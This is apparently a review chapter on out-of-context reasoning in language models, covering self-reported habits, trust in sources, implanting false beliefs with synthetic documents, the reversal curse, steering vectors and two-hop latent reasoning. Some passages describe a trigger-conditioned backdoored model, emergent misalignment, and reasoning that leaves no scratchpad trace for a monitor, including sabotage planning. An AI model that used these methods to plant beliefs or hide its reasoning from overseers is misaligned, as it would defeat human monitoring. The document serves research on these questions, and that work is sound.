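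Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model. They trained it to take risks, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. They then asked it, among other things, to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. Every answer matched the habit it had learned. A larger model, finetuned to write insecure code, described its code as insecure in 82% to 85% of answers, depending on the finetuning method. A third model had learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word. When they later asked it about the word, 56% to 72% of its answers matched its training.

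As a check, the researchers took the internal change that produced the answers about insecure code and applied it to a model answering the questions about risk. Only about 10% of its answers described a risk-taker. The answers therefore depend on the particular habit rather than on finetuning in general.

One-word answers are still weak evidence of self-knowledge. Training on risky choices might just make risk-related words more likely whenever lotteries come up, so the model would describe itself correctly by association. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes, is harder to explain this way. They finetuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options by giving each attribute a randomly chosen level of importance. The models could then report fairly accurately how much importance they gave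 each attribute, without seeing any of their own choices.

Later results are less encouraging for deployed models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of self-description unreliable unless models receive training for it. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), deployed models lack self-knowledge and describe themselves in generic terms. Different models behave alike in many ways, so a model can give a roughly accurate account of itself by describing a typical language model, but it would need knowledge of itself in particular to predict how its behaviour differs. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a habit that researchers have just trained into a model is strong and narrow, whereas most of a deployed model's habits are neither.

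Finetuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour far beyond that task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several cases. Models trained to write insecure code or give risky financial advice began to misbehave in unrelated areas. In another case, researchers trained a model to answer with bird names from the 19th century, and it began to behave as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too. No training document gave the date, but the bird names were evidence of it, and the model generalised from them much as in the example of the distances to Paris.

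### Learning which sources to trust

Real training data contains both true and false statements, so it matters which ones a model treats as true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn from the data which statements to trust. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two types of document. One type defined an alias, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. The other contained a question about an alias and the answer, for example that xyz was a queen.

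Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which marked its source. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the other never did. In a second round of finetuning, the model saw definitions of new aliases from both sources without any questions, so only the random string indicated whether to trust a definition.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It disappeared in a control experiment where each source had been right half of the time in the first round. During training, the model had learned to predict the text of both sources' definitions about equally well, yet it made more use of the reliable source's definitions. Testing whether a model can repeat a sentence from its training data therefore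 doesn't show whether the model will act on that sentence.

The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions from a third, previously unseen source than on those from the source shown to be reliable, a result that remains unexplained. The researchers note that they used only toy datasets.

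Berglund and colleagues found a stronger effect in GPT-3 on an easier task. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model what each of the other 20 chatbots did. Its answers matched the more reliable outlet's description 98% of the time if that outlet had always been right, and 92% of the time if it had been right in three cases out of four. When both outlets had been right equally often, the answers matched that same outlet's description 60% of the time, which is close to chance. The task only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to get it to act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

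*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers the best explanation of its data, which is that one source is reliable. If so, a model would need some evidence that sources differ to reach that conclusion. This may be why a source's reputation had so little effect in a later, much larger experiment, where all the documents agreed.

### How deeply a model accepts a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Believe It or Not* to test whether a model that repeats an implanted fact also believes it. They counted a fact as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, maintained it when challenged and represented it internally in the same way as facts it had learned normally. This definition is based on behaviour and measurable internal states, and leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does.

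The researchers wrote 24 false facts and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents as if it were true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. One false fact was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is usually 350°F. At about 500 tokens each, the documents for one fact totaled 20 million tokens and cost around $80. The researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't bring up the fact when it was irrelevant.

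The researchers compared the result with the original model and with two other ways of implanting a fact. One was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that a language model had written. The other was a direct edit to the weights that seemed to store the original fact.

The finetuned model used the false temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, where temperature matters only because it affects how long ovens last. Prompting also worked well on such tasks, but direct editing did not. When the researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, the finetuned model mostly kept to the implanted fact, while the prompted one often gave it up. In four-turn debates with another model, finetuned models often tried to persuade their opponent. A model instructed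 to pretend that the fact was true did badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, so the finetuned model was probably not just pretending.

A longer scratchpad hardly changed the answers. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before it answered. In one scratchpad, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still decided on 450°F. Anyone reading the scratchpad would see the false premise but not the documents it came from.

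As with the invented chatbots, the variety of the documents mattered. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Using more instructions did little for the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect reasoning. Models typically began to accept a fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It made no real difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

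The results depended heavily on how plausible a fact was to begin with. The researchers sorted the facts into four groups, ranging from events after the model's training data ended to claims that contradict basic science. The model's belief in claims of the last kind was fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the cube when it solved physics problems, but could still find the error when asked to look for it in a text making this claim. The recent events are a weak test. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising, so the original model already leaned towards the false version in which they never happened.

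The internal measurements also depended on plausibility. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, here to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. It picked out most of the false facts but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the facts the probe picked out. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have partly relied on that difference.

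By late 2026, researchers were trying to get the same effect without a separate finetuning run for each fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned a single small model on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt. They then gave it new facts in the same place. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention, in its answer or its scratchpad, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, because it almost always named the source when it went along with a fact. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up the fact more quickly than a model finetuned specifically on that fact.

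Sutradhar and Roger raised the rate further with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since the reward depended on the scratchpad as well as the answer. OpenAI had much the same problem when it trained against a monitor in 2025.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A language model trained on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space often can't say who the first woman in space was, though people who learn this fact can. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, which always began with the name for some facts and with the description for others.

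The model did well in the direction it was trained on, producing the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 50% of the time (descriptions are harder to match word for word). In the opposite direction, it scored 0.1% and 0%. For example, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." could not answer when asked who the director was. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

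Larger models, a larger dataset and additional facts that appeared in both orders did not help. Neither did paraphrases, which had made the chatbot experiment work, but every paraphrase kept the name and description in the same order. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they had no trouble with the logic. One test in the experiments on trusting sources showed the same asymmetry, with the effect appearing only when the person's name came last in the definition.

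The failure also seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of the gap, but Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty. This is probably because people write about the parents of celebrities far more often than about the children of people who aren't famous.

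Several groups have since found ways around the problem, mostly by changing what the model has to predict during training.

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one test for GLM, a model with a different training objective, where Llama scored 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the order of the words but keeping names intact.
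- Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, also suffer less from it, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026).

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that models trained on facts only in the forward order ("A is B") can be expected to fail to infer the reverse ("B is A").

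These methods may not teach the model that the two sentences express one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal worked only if the training explicitly made the model predict the name that would otherwise come first. Their measurements of the network suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, the model learned them as two facts and did not infer one from the other.

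Reversing every statement would also be a mistake, because "A cat is an animal" does not mean that an animal is a cat. A model therefore has to learn which relations can be reversed, and it seems to manage this for relations it already knows well. In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained only to predict a function's output from its input could also work out the input from the output. The researchers think this was possible because the functions were simple and the models knew from pretraining how to invert them. A model has no such prior knowledge about an invented film director.

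### Small models and the problem of memorisation

Some small models fail to draw even simple conclusions from separate documents. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA2-13B and other open models on the birth years of people with invented names such as ReverentDawn, until the model could answer more than 90% of questions about those facts. They then asked whether two of these people were born in the same year. The model was right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the prompt included both birth years, it was right every time.

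In another test, the model was trained on one person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year. It then had to give the second person's birth year. It scored 5%, the same as picking one of the 20 possible years at random. Putting the two facts side by side in one training document raised this only to 6%, and worked examples of the reasoning did not help much either. Training the model to write down both birth years before answering did help when the question was whether two people were born in the same year.

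GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from thousands of noisy distances, but a 13-billion-weight model could not compare two birth years. One difference is model size. Another is that all the documents about City 50337 are evidence for the same hidden value, so training favours a model that has that value right because it predicts all of them better. Working out that two people are the same age does not make any of the birth-year documents easier to predict. Shaki and colleagues got intermediate results with chains of inequalities, which resemble the birth-year problem. Their models mostly beat chance but did not reason consistently.

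Testing models on invented facts largely rules out memorised answers, but the models can still use skills they already have. GPT-3 could write German before it was trained on text about Pangolin, and pretraining data probably contains many examples of simple functions such as x + 14 alongside their outputs. To check how much this mattered, *Connecting the Dots* repeated the functions task with additions and subtractions of large random numbers, such as x + 883. The models still did well, although adding large numbers is not really a new skill either.

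The problem is worse with real facts, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on. This is why Berglund, Tong and colleagues call their conclusions about celebrities' parents tentative. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a model drew a particular conclusion during pretraining, when it acquires most of its knowledge. Almost all the experiments in which models succeeded finetuned them on thousands of documents about a single topic. In pretraining, the relevant documents are scattered among billions of irrelevant ones, which could make them harder to connect. But the relevant documents are also far more varied, and the chatbot and cake experiments both suggest that variety helps.

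## What training changes inside the network

After finetuning, GPT-3.5 could often identify City 50337 as Paris, although no training document contained that fact. Finetuning changes only the weights, so the new weights must produce the name. Researchers have found several ways this can happen. Sometimes training seems to store the conclusion. In other cases it stores only a new fact, and the network derives the conclusion each time it answers.

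While a network processes text, it keeps a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long, and each layer adds to those numbers. One can picture a vector as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so pushing the vectors in the direction for caution, for example, makes the model write more cautiously. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately.

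### A constant push towards a concept

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiments with hidden cities, unnamed functions and risky choices on the open model Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a finetuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter on a single well-chosen layer worked at least as well as adapters on every layer. For the cities and functions, adapters on every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, perhaps because they fitted the training examples too closely.

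With only one adapter, the researchers could see exactly what finetuning added to the network. They ran the model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleets. For the last 20 tokens of each, they subtracted the output without the adapter from the output with it. They then compared the 40 resulting vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

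which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring the sign, nearly all the pairs had a similarity close to 1. The adapter could have added something different for every token, but it had learned to add almost the same thing to a question about lotteries as to a page of naval history. In a formula,

h′ = h + c·v,

where h is the vector the original network would have produced, v is a fixed vector and c is the strength of the push. If c is also the same everywhere, finetuning amounts to adding one constant list of numbers. Researchers call v a steering vector, because adding it steers the model's behaviour.

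If an adapter does little more than add a constant vector, adding that vector by hand should have the same effect. Vectors extracted from the adapters produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably than the adapters did. The researchers also trained vectors from a random start, leaving the network unchanged. These vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on the cities, functions and risky choices. For the cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, so "constant" there means the same vector each time the codename, such as "City 12345", appears.

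They suggest that the model already represents a concept such as Tokyo, and that other parts of the network use this representation to answer questions. Training then only has to move the codename's representation towards Tokyo's. The parts that supply Tokyo's country or its food work as usual, which would explain why training on distances alone lets a model answer questions about cooking.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. When the researchers looked for the words closest to the vector from a model trained to avoid risk, they found "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, as well as the unrelated word "clarinet". But the words and word fragments closest to the vector for Tokyo had no apparent connection with the city. The researchers also built a vector for a hidden city by subtracting the model's internal state for the codename from its state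 for the real name. This vector worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, and repeated training runs produced considerably different vectors. Many different vectors can evidently have the same effect, so it is unclear whether they all lead to one existing representation.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested the idea on models that describe their own habits. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible kind, which adds b·aᵀ to a weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For any input x, this adds (a · x)·b to the matrix's output, so the input changes only the size and sign of the added vector, which always lies along b. One such adapter on one layer did about as well as much larger adapters on every layer when the model had to describe its attitude to risk or its insecure code, and slightly worse at naming the word it was steering people towards.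 A directly trained constant vector did no worse than the adapter. For insecure code, 87% of answers matched the training with the vector and 85% with the adapter. The vectors for risk and insecure code were close to perpendicular, which would explain why the insecure-code vector had little effect on answers about risk.

A constant vector can make a big difference to a model's behavior without containing much new knowledge. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector at the end of every prompt was enough to produce this behavior, apparently because it changed what the attention heads picked up from the earlier text. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger, whether the researchers used a vector or an adapter. In reinforcement learning, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues,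 2025) found that steering vectors could account for much of the improvement in reasoning from full finetuning. One of these vectors mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step".

Training on a narrow dataset may shift a model's activations in a constant direction because the documents all have something in common. If every document is about baking, a constant shift towards baking makes them all easier to predict. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on three small models trained on false facts. They measured the average shift caused by finetuning and cancelled it while the model ran. All three models became worse at predicting their finetuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. They therefore interpret the shift as a kind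 of overfitting. Adding one ordinary text for every ten finetuning documents made the shift much weaker, and broad training on chat data left little or no trace of this kind.

This makes it doubtful that pretraining stores many conclusions as a constant push, since pretraining covers nearly every topic. The model also learned the false cake temperature even though half of the finetuning documents were ordinary web pages. Such knowledge probably has to become active only when the text is relevant to it.

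### Why some knowledge is easier to build on

If finetuning builds on representations that a model already has, it should work best where the network can easily use them. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* by attaching new labels to facts the model already knew. For example, they might assign "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia, then finetune a model on statements that, in a certain novel, the emblem of Paris is a crab. The statements never mentioned continents. If the model then gave Munich a crab too, it had used what it already knew about where the two cities are.

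Before finetuning, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could identify the continent from the model's internal state for each place name. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the classifier's performance correlated with the model's success on the new labels at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the old facts correlated with that success at only 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's performance. So a model may be able to state a fact but fail to use it when applying the new labels.

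The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. When a finetuned model wrongly gave Munich a zebra, the classifier had often ranked Asia high for Munich. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors. These are correlations, and some other property of the network could make old facts easy for the classifier to read and easy for the model to use.

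The original model also matters in emergent misalignment, where bad behavior learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's internal states on a set of questions could predict how well-behaved the finetuned model's answers to them would be. Finetuning also shifted the internal states in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions.

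### How a model links facts about people it has just learned of

Munich's location was already in the pretraining data. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied what happens when a model learns about new people. For example, it tested whether a model that learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, concludes that Raul speaks French.

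One analysis used a tiny transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its training data covered 80 invented people in 20 groups of four, where each group shared a city and a language. The data gave everyone's city but only one person's language in each group. The model had to predict the other 60 people's languages.

An ordinary attention head uses a value matrix to select what to carry over from a token, then an output matrix to turn that information into scores for possible answers. Theorists often multiply the two into a single matrix to simplify the mathematics. If the matrices are large enough, this doesn't change what the model can represent. The model with separate (factorised) matrices and the model with a combined matrix both learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised model got the missing languages right.

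The difference comes from how gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, chooses among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Here it tends towards the solution with the smallest weights for a given margin between right and wrong answers. With a single matrix W, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, gradient descent instead keeps down the combined size of the two factors, W_O and W_V. For a given product W = W_O·W_Vᵀ,

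the smallest possible ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²) = the nuclear norm of W.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. It is low when the same pattern repeats. A simplified example has one unknown entry, x, for the link between Raul and French:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

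The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. Training on a single matrix therefore leaves Raul with no link to French, because no training example requires one. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 but falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, because the two columns are then identical. Factorised matrices therefore favour filling the gap with the pattern that Alice and Raul already share. (In the real model, training fixes the margins between answers and not the individual entries, but the effect is similar.)

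For people whose language was missing from training, the researchers proved that the right answer beats every other by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people in each group whose language the training data gives, and m_test the number whose language it leaves out. With one and three, as here, the margin is at least 0.58. It is positive as soon as one person in each group has both facts, which helps explain why models can pick up a link from very few examples.

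The argument also applies when neither fact causes the other. If the training data says that Alice lives in Paris and programs in Java, the same process leads the model to conclude that Raul, who also lives in Paris, programs in Java too. Huang and colleagues call this hallucination. They tested it on five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model a city or other fact about every invented person, and a second fact about only a fifth of them. For the others, they ranked the correct second fact among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank.

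With real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. Made-up links between sports and music gave 0.17 to 1.28, and links between professions and colours gave 0.82 to 1.84. A model that guessed at random among the five colours would average 2. Most models clearly learned the made-up links, but the weakest results were little better than guessing. Pairing real cities with the wrong languages gave averages from 0.19 for Gemma to 4.55 for Qwen. Existing knowledge can apparently make a false link much harder to learn.

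"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for some of these answers. If everyone in the data who lives in Paris and has a known programming language uses Java, Java is a sensible guess for Raul. The guess may be right or wrong, depending on facts outside the data, but the same training process produces it either way.

In the tiny model, training stores the conclusion in the weights. The question contains only Raul's name and the relation "speaks", and the weights already link Raul to French. The forward pass therefore involves only recall and doesn't need Paris as an intermediate step.

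It is less certain that large models work this way. The proof for factorised matrices assumes that the attention head always gives the name and the relation equal weight, and the tests on the five language models measured only their answers, not the mechanism inside them. The explanation also requires training data that includes both facts for some people. No document about City 50337 gave the name of a hidden city, so Huang and colleagues' result doesn't explain how GPT-3.5 learned to say "Paris".

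### Storing a fact and working out its implications later

A model can also store only the new fact and work out its implications when someone asks. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned the open model OLMo-7b on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then complete a sentence about the language people speak in John Doe's city.

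Feng and colleagues divide the work of answering the question among three groups of components, which they collectively call extractive structures. Informative components store the new link between John Doe and Tokyo. Upstream components process the question so that the name reaches this stored link. Downstream components use knowledge from pretraining to get from Tokyo to Japanese.

To find the informative components, the researchers put the finetuned weights of one component at a time into the original model and measured how much its answer improved. For the question about language, these were mainly MLPs in the early and middle layers that process John Doe's name, while the downstream components were in the late layers. The fact that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo had to be in the late layers instead. To name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, the model must first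 recall the known fact that the temple is in Tokyo, and only then use the new one.

They checked this by keeping some layers fixed during finetuning. The table gives the average rank of the correct implication, where 0 is best.

| Layers kept fixed | New fact comes first (language) | New fact comes second (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
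| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly in all three finetuned versions, so the difference showed only in the implications.

Feng and colleagues think that extractive structures form during pretraining when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. The model could memorise the implication as a separate fact or learn to derive it from the stored one. If they are right, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, they assigned each city a random animal and invented the verbs "dax" and "wug". If John Doe daxes Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wugs the tiger. They trained models on such facts and implications in different orders, then trained them on only the "dax" facts about new people.

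Models trained on the facts before their implications, or on both mixed together, could work out the animals for the new people. Models trained on all the implications first did much worse, though they learned the same training sentences equally well. The pattern also held in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b. This result fits the hypothesis, since a model can't learn to derive implications from facts it doesn't yet know. But even the models that saw the implications first improved slightly, and the researchers could not explain why.

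They also predicted that they could move an extractive structure from one model to another. They trained one model on the facts and then on the implications, and recorded how the second stage changed its weights. They added this change to another model, which had learned a different set of facts about the same people:

W_graft = W_other facts + (W_facts and implications − W_facts).

The second model should give the first model's animals if the change contained only memorised answers, but animals that matched its own facts if the change contained a way to get from cities to animals. The average rank of the animals that matched its own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control experiment, where the change came from a model trained on the implications alone, their average rank was 8.38. The first model's animals also improved, to an average rank of 3.30, so the change contained some memorised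 answers as well.

These experiments imitate pretraining with a short extra round of training. Out-of-context reasoning also often appeared only at certain learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Still, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models can combine a new fact with one from pretraining but not two new facts learned separately, which would fit the idea that pretraining supplies the downstream components.

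### Whether to call it reasoning

In online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, some readers objected to calling such results reasoning. They argued that before finetuning, a model can already discuss the function x − 176 if someone writes it in the prompt, so the model must have some way to represent it. In their view, each training step slightly strengthens the connection between the function's name and this representation. By the end, the name triggers the representation, and the model works with the function using abilities it gained in pretraining. One reader suggested that if this counts as reasoning, everything else a language model writes might too.

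Wang and colleagues' results support much of this objection. If adding a single vector can make a model identify a hidden city, it seems odd to say that the vector reasoned its way to the answer. But the objection overstates how automatic the process is. Treutlein and colleagues replied that their models learned to predict a function's outputs much more reliably than to describe the function. In an informal check, success at predicting outputs for inputs outside the training range correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with success at defining the function. If training simply connected each name to a complete concept, one would expect a stronger correlation.

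One can also object that reasoning involves more than association. A view that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege holds that a person infers something only if they take the premises to support it. Huang and colleagues' tiny model doesn't seem to meet this standard, since the same kind of adjustment links Raul to both French and Java. Feng and colleagues' experiments look more like reasoning, because the model seems to recall one fact and use it to retrieve another, though this is still far from weighing evidence. Evans uses "reasoning" more broadly, to include both logical and probabilistic inference, so even the gradual identification of Paris can qualify under that definition.

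Another reader thought each association was unremarkable on its own but worried that training could build new associations on earlier ones, producing a chain of conclusions that appear in no document and that nobody has checked. The models in those tests failed to combine two separately learned facts, which suggests that such chains are harder to form than one might expect, at least for those models.

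These processes leave no written steps for a monitor to read. A scratchpad might begin with "Raul speaks French" or "Raul programs in Java", and either would look like a fact the model had remembered. The monitor could check whether the rest of the plan followed from that sentence, but it could not tell from the scratchpad that the model had inferred the sentence rather than read it, or which people in the training data had led to the inference.

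## Combining remembered facts without writing them down

The simplest test of latent reasoning is a two-step, or "two-hop", question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model must recall that John Lennon performed the song, recall who his wife was, and answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, without writing "Lennon". Researchers usually count only questions for which the model can state each fact separately, so that a wrong answer suggests it failed to combine them.

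Safety researchers care about these questions because they require only two steps of reasoning. A model that could not do two steps internally would presumably have to write down most of a plan to sabotage a project, where a monitor could read it.

### Why the order of the layers matters

An ordinary network passes the vectors through its layers once, from first to last, before it outputs the next token. According to earlier work cited in Balesni, Korbak and Evans's *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a network stores a fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. When the network processes the word "Imagine", some of these layers add information about John Lennon to the word's vector. Later layers must then combine that information with the word "spouse" to retrieve Yoko Ono.

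The network therefore has to look up the second fact after the first. Suppose it stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 20 and Lennon's marriage around layer 10. By the time it has retrieved Lennon, it has already passed the layers that store his marriage. A scratchpad removes this problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and the model can use every layer to look up his wife.

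If networks scattered facts evenly across their layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model limited only by this order should then get about half of its two-step questions right, or more if it stores some facts in several places. A score far below 50% suggests that something else is also limiting the model.

### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans finetuned models on 693 pairs of linked synthetic facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers chose odd names like these because they wanted each to be a single token. For 450 of the pairs, the training data included the two separate facts and a two-step question combining them, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models how to handle such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept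 the two-step questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts, and they did well on the new two-step questions when they could first write down the linking fact, such as that Russ's wife was Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question.

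The researchers then tried to make Llama combine the facts. They first tried to store the facts in the right order across the layers by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all layers on the two-step questions. They went through these stages twice so that the model would not forget the earlier ones. The model still performed at about chance level, so the order can't have been the only obstacle.

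They also added a training signal that rewarded the network for having the intermediate name, such as Hay, in its internal state at layer 10. They measured this either by comparing that layer's vector with the name's input vector or by using the logit lens, a technique that reads a middle layer's vector as if it were the network's final output. The network learned to produce the names for its training questions but not for new ones. The signal also did nothing to make later layers use the name.

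Llama did better than chance when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document. Accuracy changed little when the two facts were separated by text saying how tall Russ and Hay were and that they went climbing together. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, though the model still gave the correct city more probability than a random one. This is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than it looks, because a document that mentions Russ and later the city Showing trains the model to predict one from the other. The model may therefore have stored a direct link between them and needed only one step to answer.

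An untrained Llama also beat chance when its prompt contained both facts, mixed in with ten other chains. It did not have to retrieve the facts from its weights, because attention heads could carry them over from the prompt.

The clearest success came from combining one invented fact with one real one. The researchers finetuned Llama on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked what year her favorite programming language came out. Nadia is invented, so the model could not have read the answer anywhere. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, such as people's countries of birth, and asked 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a scratchpad, it answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions, about a third of what it could have answered by combining everything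 it knew.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. In preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain it.

### What small networks have to practise

Studies of small networks suggest an explanation. Researchers train these networks from scratch on invented symbols, so they know exactly what the training data contains. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers can learn to combine facts stored in their weights, but do so reliably only if training continues long after they overfit the training data.

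Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked more closely at which facts such a network can combine. Both groups trained eight-layer networks. Every fact appeared in the training data by itself, but only some also appeared in two-step training questions. These are the "practised" facts in the table, which shows how the networks did on new two-step questions.

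| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Success, after long training |
| Not practised | Practised | Some success, later in training |
| Practised | Not practised | Failure |
| Not practised | Not practised | Failure |

Ye and colleagues describe three stages of learning. The network first memorises its training data, including the answers to the two-step training questions. Much later, it begins to answer new questions that combine practised facts. Finally, it can also answer questions whose first step uses an unpractised fact, although this stage appeared only when 80% of the facts were practised, not 50% or 30%. The network never learned to use an unpractised fact as the second step.

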